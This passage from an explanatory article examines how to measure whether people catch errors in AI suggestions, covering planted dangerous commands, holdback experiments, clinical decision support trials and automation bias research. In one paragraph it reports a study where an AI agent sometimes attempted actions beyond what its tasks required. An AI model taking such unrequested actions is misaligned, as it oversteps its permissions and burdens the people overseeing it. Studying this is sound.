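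The published results also leave out how often the testers refused safe commands. Without that number, the study gives an over-reliance rate of about 86% but doesn't show how well testers could tell planted commands from safe ones. A tester who refused commands at random would also have caught some of the planted ones.

### What the user could have known

A missed error isn't always the user's fault. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. It traces 80 of the reports to users who had switched off approval prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds of them in a session. In 31, the user approved a prompt that didn't make clear what would happen. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. Planting such a command as a test would reveal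 little about users' attention, because they could read the whole prompt and still not see the danger. Anthropic avoided this problem by choosing commands that were obviously dangerous.

Researchers can also build a simulated day around requests that a careful person should refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) did this with an agent that sometimes tried to go beyond what its tasks required. In one version, participants first wrote rules for which kinds of action the agent could always take, could never take, or had to ask about. Of their 140 rules, 114 required the agent to ask. Participants later personally approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead.

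The 148 actions include only those that went ahead, not the requests that participants refused, so 133 out of 148 can't be read as a 90% over-reliance rate. The figure does show that the rules rarely failed on their own, because in most cases the software asked, as instructed, and the person said yes. All the requests involving private data in that simulated day were unnecessary, so participants would have lost nothing by choosing "never", but 23 of 35 chose "ask".

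### Errors in replies to patients

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a similar test in medicine. Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

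At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in it. Treating edits as proof of careful review would have wrongly counted those doctors as careful.

Even so, 90% of the doctors said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

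The simulation used fictitious patients and 20 doctors, so each doctor accounts for five percentage points. Clinicians in live trials may have edited more heavily because they take more care with real patients, or only because they choose which drafts to work on. More than a fifth of the simulation's drafts contained an error. If errors are rarer in real use, doctors have less reason to expect them and may miss more of them.

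*For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, explains that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A test that plants only wrong doses and misspelled names will therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors. But *For the record* also cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

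### The cost of planting errors in a real product

All these tests took place in simulations or classrooms. A company running one on its customers would also have to make sure that an accepted error did no damage. Anthropic's method of changing only the text works for a command, because the software controls what runs. It wouldn't work for a message to a patient unless the system stopped the message before it went out.

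The company would also have to deceive its customers. The students using Clover did not know that some suggestions were deliberately bad, and a university ethics board had approved the deception. Customers who discovered a similar deception might reasonably stop trusting the product, and might start rejecting good suggestions too.

Planting fewer errors reduces both problems but makes the results less certain. If a company plants an error in one of every 200 suggestions, it needs 10,000 suggestions to collect 50 tests. If users catch 15 of the 50, the catch rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. That is precise enough to compare two designs with very different catch rates. But one employee might see only a handful of planted errors in a month, which is too few to judge that person by.

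Finally, a planted error may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own. Hutchison and colleagues acknowledge that Clover's errors don't fully reproduce the mistakes a model makes spontaneously. They call the planted errors "inconsistent" with what the student was trying to do, rather than "incorrect", because a student could accept one and later turn it into working code.

### Time spent and other signs of careful review

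Planting errors is awkward, so it would be convenient to tell from ordinary logs who was paying attention. Response time is the obvious measure to try. In the Clover study, students took an average of 12.2 seconds to respond to a suggestion, and individual students' averages ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds.

Students who took longer tended to accept fewer of the planted errors, but the correlation (−0.26) fell just short of the usual threshold for significance with 55 students. They also did slightly worse on the final tests (−0.17), which could easily be chance. Response time is hard to interpret because a student may pause to think, because she is lost, or to talk to a friend, and she may respond quickly because she isn't reading or because she knows the material and recognises a bad line at once.

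Students who ran the program more often passed somewhat more of the tests (0.26), but they also tended to accept more of the planted errors, so running it often may not be a sign of care. Perhaps they took suggestions quickly and relied on the tests to find the mistakes. That is sensible when a mistake is easy to undo, but not when approving something like the deletion of a database. The share of suggestions that students took with Tab was still a much better guide to missed errors than the time they spent. Hutchison and colleagues conclude that no single measure reliably shows whether a student is thinking critically.

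Very short review times are much better evidence of how carefully someone checked a suggestion than long ones. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the American health insurer Cigna refused payment for some tests and treatments. Software called PxDx flagged claims where the procedure was not on Cigna's list of acceptable ones for the patient's diagnosis, and a company doctor then signed the refusals. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 refusals.

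If the doctors did spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, they were not reviewing cases individually, because no one can open a patient's file that quickly. This is true however good or bad the software's matches were. An average of two minutes would have shown only that they had time to review each case. A minimum reading time is therefore useful for detecting approvals made without review, but if an employer rewards people for spending longer on each case, some will soon leave the file open without reading it.

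Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, and said it was neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. The company added that the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from receiving care. What the software is called makes little difference to the measurement, because the log still records a doctor's agreement with a computer's proposal, and the time stamps cast doubt on whether the doctor considered it.

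### Outcomes that nobody sees

Results can suggest whether users were right to reject a suggestion, even without a measure of their attention. If a doctor overrides an alert and the patient falls ill, the alert was presumably worth heeding. But only five of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at adverse drug events, although all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. Collecting outcomes takes time, and most harm has several possible causes. A more fundamental difficulty, which statisticians call the selective labels problem, is that the data never include the result of the option nobody chose.

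Suppose doctors receive 1,000 alerts about a dangerous drug combination. They accept 400 and cancel the second drug. They override the other 600, and 12 of those patients (2%) have a bad reaction. That 2% may greatly understate how often the alerts were right, because the doctors presumably overrode the ones that looked least worrying. The other 400 patients may have been at much greater risk, but none of them took the combination, so the log cannot show whether the alerts prevented 100 reactions or none.

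The rate of reactions if every patient had taken both drugs would be:

overall rate = share overridden × rate among overridden + share accepted × rate among accepted

The first three numbers are 0.6, 2% and 0.4, and the last is unknown. The overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if none of the 400 would have reacted, to 41.2%, if all of them would have. Medical knowledge can rule out the extremes, but the hospital's own data can't, however much of it there is.

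Even the outcomes that do appear are a rough guide to whether the user was right. If an alert correctly warns of a 5% risk, 95 of every 100 patients whose doctors ignore it will be fine. Each of those doctors could take her own patient's outcome as proof that she was right to ignore the alert.

Insurers have the same problem, because they usually discover that a refusal was wrong only if the patient appeals. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), on a lawsuit against Cigna, reports that about 80% of appealed refusals were overturned. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If both figures applied to the same 1,000 refusals, 50 patients would appeal and 40 would win. The other 950 refusals would remain untested, so the true share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 4% to 99%.

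Cigna would not be justified in claiming 96% accuracy because 960 refusals stood, nor would a critic be justified in saying that most refusals were wrong because 80% of appeals succeeded. People with a strong case are probably more likely to appeal, so 80% is likely too high for the whole group. But many patients pay a bill of a few hundred dollars because appealing is a nuisance, and their claims may have been as good as those of the people who appealed.

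A first appeal can also reach the wrong decision. ProPublica describes a doctor, Nick van Terheyden, whose insurer, Cigna, refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test even though the test had confirmed that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. An analyst who checked the outcome after the first appeal would have wrongly recorded the refusal as correct.

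A modest amount of expert review can supply much of the missing information about claims, because the patient's file still exists. Suppose an independent doctor examined a random 100 of the 950 refusals that nobody appealed and found 20 of them wrong. The estimate for all 1,000 would then be about 23%, with a plausible range of roughly 16% to 30%. The cancelled prescriptions are harder to check because no file records whether a patient would have reacted to a drug she never took. The hospital would need to know what happened to similar patients whose doctors never saw the alert.

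## Comparing results with and without the suggestion

A company that controls its own software can find out what users would have done without a suggestion by withholding it from a random group of them, called a holdback. Suppose an accounting program suggests sending a reminder about an unpaid invoice. Of 10,000 users who see the suggestion, 3,000 (30%) send a reminder. Of 1,000 users in the holdback, 240 (24%) send one anyway.

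incremental effect = 30% − 24% = 6 percentage points

share of acceptances due to the suggestion = 6 ÷ 30 = 20%

About 2,400 of the 3,000 users would have sent a reminder anyway, so the suggestion led only about 600 to send one. A dashboard that counts acceptances would attribute all 3,000 reminders to the suggestion.

The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 9 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the small holdback, and showing the suggestion to another 10,000 people would barely reduce it. The 20% is a net figure. If the suggestion annoyed some users into not sending a reminder, more than 600 others must have sent one because of it. The comparison doesn't show whether anyone got paid sooner, which the company would have to measure separately.

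### Holdbacks and shadow mode

A holdback works as follows:

1. Choose at random who goes without suggestions. It is usually better to choose people than single occasions, because someone who sees a suggestion on Monday may remember it on Tuesday.
2. Record each moment when a person in the holdback would have seen a suggestion.
3. Measure the same result in both groups, over the same length of time.
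4. Compare everyone who was due to see a suggestion with everyone in the holdback, including people who ignored it. Those who accept a suggestion are often the ones who were going to act anyway, so looking only at them would exaggerate the effect.

The second step requires shadow mode, in which the software runs the model for the holdback and logs its output without showing it. Suppose only one user in ten has an unpaid invoice. Without shadow mode, the company would have to compare all its users, and the 6-point effect would shrink to 0.6 points. The company would need about ten times as many users to detect the smaller effect.

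Shadow mode works best for the first suggestion each person would receive. After that, the people who see suggestions may start to work differently, so the model responds to different work in the two groups.

### Amazon's recommendations

Some companies won't withhold suggestions, because they expect to lose sales. Researchers can then look for a natural experiment, an event that happens to separate the effect of a suggestion from the interest people already had.

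*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) compares visits to Amazon product pages with and without the "Customers who bought this also bought" lists. Clicks on recommendations of all kinds accounted for about 30% of product page visits in the data. But a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat may have searched for a hat anyway. Sharma and colleagues call this a convenience click. A causal click leads to a page the shopper would not otherwise have visited.

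To separate the two, they looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped to at least five times its usual level, while the number of people going directly to the recommended products stayed fairly steady. Suppose a book normally gets 100 visits a week, which lead to 12 clicks on its recommendations. After a television programme mentions it, the book gets 1,000 extra visits, which lead to 30 extra clicks on its recommendations. Since direct interest in the recommended books hasn't changed, the recommendations probably caused those 30 clicks.

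causal click rate = extra clicks ÷ extra visits = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

causal share of ordinary clicks = (3% × 100 visits) ÷ 12 clicks = 25%

The other nine clicks in an ordinary week would probably have happened some other way. These numbers are invented, but they match the real result. In records of 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million people over nine months in 2013 and 2014, Sharma and colleagues found about 4,300 suitable jumps in traffic. They estimated a causal click rate of about 3% and concluded that at least 75% of the clicks would probably have happened without the recommendations.

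The main weakness, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who arrive after a television mention may not behave like ordinary shoppers. If they look at one page and leave, the method will underestimate how much recommendations influence everyone else. Sharma and colleagues also measured page views because they couldn't reliably identify purchases. But they cite a randomised experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site that supports the general conclusion. Showing recommendations raised page views per user by only 5% to 9%, whereas estimates from simple click counts are usually 10% to 30% of a site's activity.

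### Training a recommender on its own holdback

A model trained to predict acceptance will favour people who were going to act anyway, because they are the easiest to predict. A music service might keep recommending a singer's new album to fans who check for her releases every week. *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues, August 2026) describes how Spotify tried to avoid this. Spotify already withheld some recommendations at random in its routine testing. The researchers used those cases to train a model that predicts both how likely a user is to play something if Spotify recommends it and how likely they are to play it if Spotify doesn't.

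Spotify measured plays with the recommendation and plays in the holdback over different periods, so subtracting one rate from the other can mislead. It credited a recommendation only with plays that followed within minutes or hours, but it counted the holdback's plays over two days, because people take longer to find music by themselves. Suppose 20% of people who see an album recommended play it within the hour, and 24% of the holdback play it within two days. Subtracting gives −4 points, which suggests that the recommendation reduced plays, but the 20% leaves out everyone who saw the recommendation and played the album the next day.

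The researchers instead set a threshold for each prediction, so that Spotify shows a recommendation only if the user is likely to play the item after seeing it and unlikely to play it otherwise. In a two-week test on millions of users, adding the second condition cut the number of recommendations by 7.1%. Listening to recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ruled out a fall of more than about 0.9%. Spotify could use the freed space to recommend something else.

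The test doesn't show that about 93% of Spotify's original recommendations were reaching people who would not otherwise have found the content, although Vlontzos and colleagues infer this. They chose the thresholds partly to reach a target for cutting recommendations, and a stricter threshold would have removed more than 7%. The 93% also can't be compared with Amazon's 25%, because it is a share of the recommendations shown, not of the ones people acted on.

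### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

The fullest example of these methods comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often no specialist to consult. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no concerns, yellow if it has advice the clinician can choose to open, and red if it has a warning she must acknowledge before continuing. She doesn't have to change her decision after a red warning.

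Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. About half the clinicians at each clinic, chosen at random, could see AI Consult's responses. For the others, it ran in shadow mode.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the visit was red. At the start, clinicians who saw the warnings left 35% to 40% of visits in red. The rate was about the same in the shadow group, who saw no warnings, so the tool was changing very little. Without this comparison, Penda might have concluded that clinicians who saw the warnings were resolving most of the problems in response to them.

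Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound. They sped up the software, coached clinicians, and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The rate among clinicians with the tool then fell to 20%, while the shadow group's stayed at about 40%. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any warning appeared. The share of their visits in which the tool's first response to any part was red fell from 45% to 35%.

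To find out whether care had improved, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

These are large improvements, but the doctors judged the care from written records. AI Consult led clinicians to write longer notes, which can make the same care look better. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

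The patients' own reports were less clear. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain the difference, and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. Those whose doctors had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%, against 12.3% of those given only appropriate ones), perhaps because they had received the drugs they wanted. A tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could therefore look worse by this measure.

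The study also shows the risk of withholding suggestions. A young adult in the shadow group came in with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and later died. AI Consult had logged several red alerts calling for closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see the alerts. Nobody can know whether the patient would have lived if the clinician had seen them. But hiding a tool's warnings becomes harder to justify as the evidence that they are right gets stronger.

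### The randomised trial of AI Consult

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda's clinics, run mainly to find out whether patients benefited. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians made these judgements without knowing which group a patient was in.

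Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. The adjustment could change the direction of the result because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which readers could easily take to mean that treatment failed for fewer patients in the AI group.

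The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and did not follow 23.2%. The acceptance rate is therefore about 20% or about 77%, depending on whether partial acceptance counts.

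The physicians considered 716 (71.6%) of the clinicians' decisions about these alerts unjustified. Clinicians had rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of the decisions the physicians objected to, the clinician had followed some or all of the advice. In most of these, the clinician had probably followed too little of it.

Patients might have done better if clinicians had followed more of the alerts, but a suggestion can be appropriate and still make no difference. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI Consult. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds its advice helpful about half the time, and that the rest is seldom wrong. She described a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a sign of a defect that she said she would otherwise have missed. One such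 case can matter enormously to a family without noticeably changing the results of a trial of 9,691 patients.

Both studies probably understate the effect somewhat, because clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same buildings. One clinician in the 2025 study said that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. Whatever those colleagues learned made the two groups more alike.

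### Why people who accept more are a poor comparison

If a company has no holdback, its analysts may compare people who accept many suggestions with people who accept few. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) show why this is risky in *Generative AI at Work*. They studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which proposed replies for the agents to use, edit or ignore. The gradual introduction let them compare agents who already had the assistant with agents who didn't yet. Agents with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average.

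Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average. The fifth of agents who followed the most in their first month became nearly 25% more productive, while the fifth who followed the fewest gained about 10%. A manager could easily mistake this for proof that everyone should follow more suggestions.

But the agents chose which suggestions to follow. Suppose Maya mostly answers common payroll questions, and Tom gets unusual ones about tax treaties. The assistant has seen thousands of questions like Maya's, so its suggestions to her are good and she uses half of them. Its suggestions to Tom are poor and he uses a tenth. Maya will gain more than Tom, but ordering Tom to accept half of his suggestions would give his customers worse answers. The heavy users might also have improved faster for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

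Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They add that the agents who followed the fewest suggestions at first followed many more after a few months, which suggests that they had come to find them useful. This is reasonable evidence, but the most skilled agents increased their use just as quickly as everyone else, even though their overall productivity did not rise significantly and they resolved slightly fewer of their customers' problems. They may have accepted more suggestions to save effort. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found that AI disrupted the work of top agents. It improved interactions with customers but not how often their problems got solved.

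When technical failures at the company took the assistant offline, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. This improvement appeared among agents who had followed many suggestions early on, but not among those who had often ignored them. The estimates are rough because the failures were rare, but they suggest that agents learned from the replies they used. If so, an experiment that takes suggestions away from experienced users for a week will underestimate the suggestions' effect. A holdback of new users who have never had the tool avoids this problem.

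### Comparing the person with the model

A holdback compares people who have the model's help with people who don't, so it doesn't show how the model would do alone. The clinicians in Seoul improved from 64% to 90% accuracy with a model's help, and the model alone scored 95%. The combination looks like a success compared with the clinicians alone, but not compared with the model alone.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The combination tended to do better than people alone when people outperformed the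 AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated it for generative AI in October 2026, with AI agents finding the papers and extracting the numbers. It covers 420 papers, and the pattern is similar:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
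| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A value of 0.53 means the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. The second comparison has much less evidence, because only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included a score for the AI alone. For most experiments on generative AI, we therefore can't tell whether the person added anything.

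Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other differences between the experiments could explain this. They checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models that are no longer the best available.

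### When programmers won't work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial from early 2025 that people still cite as evidence that AI slows programmers down. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

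METR (2026), the research organisation that ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The results changed considerably:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

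The later figures probably understate how much AI helped, because developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and one who did take part completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The tasks on which AI would have saved the most time were therefore the least likely to be in the trial.

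METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Measuring time became harder too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis, estimates an average speedup of 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer.

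The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that programmers have since largely replaced. The second trial's problem will affect other products as they improve, because people who depend on a tool are the least willing to join a holdback. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose.

### From written code to finished software

Finishing each task faster doesn't necessarily mean finishing more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: completions, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work by themselves. The researchers estimated how much each kind of output grew after a developer had adopted all three:

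| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. A company that measured the tools by the amount of code its programmers accepted would greatly overestimate its gains. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Extra code can't easily replace that work, so unreleased code accumulates. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the code is bad, and He and colleagues found no increase in the share of reverts at the company they studied.

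Nobody assigned these developers to use AI, and a programmer may adopt a new tool just as she starts a big project. To reduce this problem, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who seem not to use AI in the current year may be using it privately. The two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and the same test on tools without AI did not show the same effects. But anything else that changed on GitHub during that year could affect the estimates. The data also leave out most software that companies build for their own use.

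The researchers then looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and less so in Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not go up in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones, but it isn't yet possible to tell from the data which explanation is right.

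## Why people follow wrong suggestions

People working with a model often do worse than the model alone, or than they would have done without it. One reason is that they go along with it when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of examining the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like a doctor who cancels a good prescription because of a mistaken warning. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, like a doctor who doesn't notice that two drugs interact because the software showed no warning.

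An acceptance log can reveal errors of commission but not errors of omission. If the software shows no warning about a dangerous prescription, the doctor has no suggestion to accept or reject, so the log has no entry for that prescription.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Both errors above are therefore forms of misuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, note that earlier research had found plenty of both misuse and disuse. The two are connected, because software that warns less often raises fewer false alarms, a common cause of disuse, but misses more problems. Parasuraman and Riley also describe "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without considering the effect on the people who have to work with the result. They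 argue that this encourages both misuse and disuse, so a user's mistake may stem from a designer's or manager's decision.

### The flight-simulation experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from a simple flight simulator. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button when the aircraft passed certain points or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map never were.

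Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave correct instructions for 88 of them, no prompt for six and wrong instructions for the other six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the six with no prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
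| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and all but one student followed at least one, even though the screen in front of them showed that the instructions were wrong.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that this research should raise serious concerns about cockpit design. But students with the aid still got about five more events in 100 right overall. Whether the aid is worth using depends on which events they miss, since five more routine button presses would not make up for missing one engine fire.

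The students were taking part for course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk. However, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that professional pilots also made such errors in a simulator.

### Attention, anchoring and rare errors

An aid may lead people to turn their attention to something else. This would explain why Skitka's students missed so many events the aid didn't announce, but the spare attention should then have helped them fly better. They didn't track the target significantly more accurately than the students without the aid, and they found the work just as hard. They seem to have watched the gauges less without doing much better at anything else.

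Another explanation is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls their judgement towards it. This may be why people in Tejeda and colleagues' experiment accepted fewer suggestions when they had to give their own answer first. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that a plausible diagnosis from a model may stop a clinician considering less common ones. Further evidence comes from Mosier's pilots, who, when explaining their decisions afterwards, were likely to "remember" seeing signs that they would have expected but that had not been there.

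Skitka tested whether people look at the other evidence and dismiss it, or never look. In one of three further experiments, 70 students imagined flying a plane filling with smoke. The computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They generally followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), they averaged 0.01. The other two experiments, about a car and a nuclear power plant, also found no general preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had not checked the gauges, since people who saw both sources side by side gave them equal weight.

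That conclusion fits gauges, which are easy to read, better than it fits medical images. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 20% when it was wrong. Since the task was to read the image, they presumably looked at it, and the suggestion may have changed what they saw. Every reading came with a suggestion, though, so the 60-point gap includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones.

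Rare errors are a third possible cause. AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a model rarely makes mistakes, and so miss the few it does make. Anthropic's study of planted commands fits this, because testers caught the dangerous command less often late in a session. Most laboratory experiments can't test the idea, because they need many errors to get a result from a few participants. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cites the high error rate as one reason not to apply the mammography figures directly to practice. People followed wrong suggestions even when nearly a third of all suggestions were wrong, so automation bias can occur even when errors are common. But an experiment with so many errors may underestimate how often people would miss an error in a product that seldom makes one.

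### Effort and responsibility

Checking a suggestion also takes work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a model more as its output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for the tasks people most want help with. A doctor can check a drug's spelling in seconds, but to check a diagnosis she may have to repeat most of the reasoning the model was meant to save her.

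People may also feel that the aid has taken over responsibility. After the simulator experiment, Skitka asked students whether the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and map. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). Since they answered afterwards, some may have been explaining mistakes they already knew about.

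Skitka's next experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors of either kind, even though both members were responsible for watching the screen. Perhaps each left the checking to the other, as well as to the aid. But the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, which left them little time to watch the screen. A company that adds a second reviewer with a full workload of her own may see little improvement for the same reason.

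Mosier and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Feeling accountable may make people more careful, or it may simply be more common among people who are already careful.

### Doctors given flawed recommendations

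Chatbots have made these questions more pressing because they give fluent reasons for their wrong answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional sources. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT.

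Doctors who received only sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

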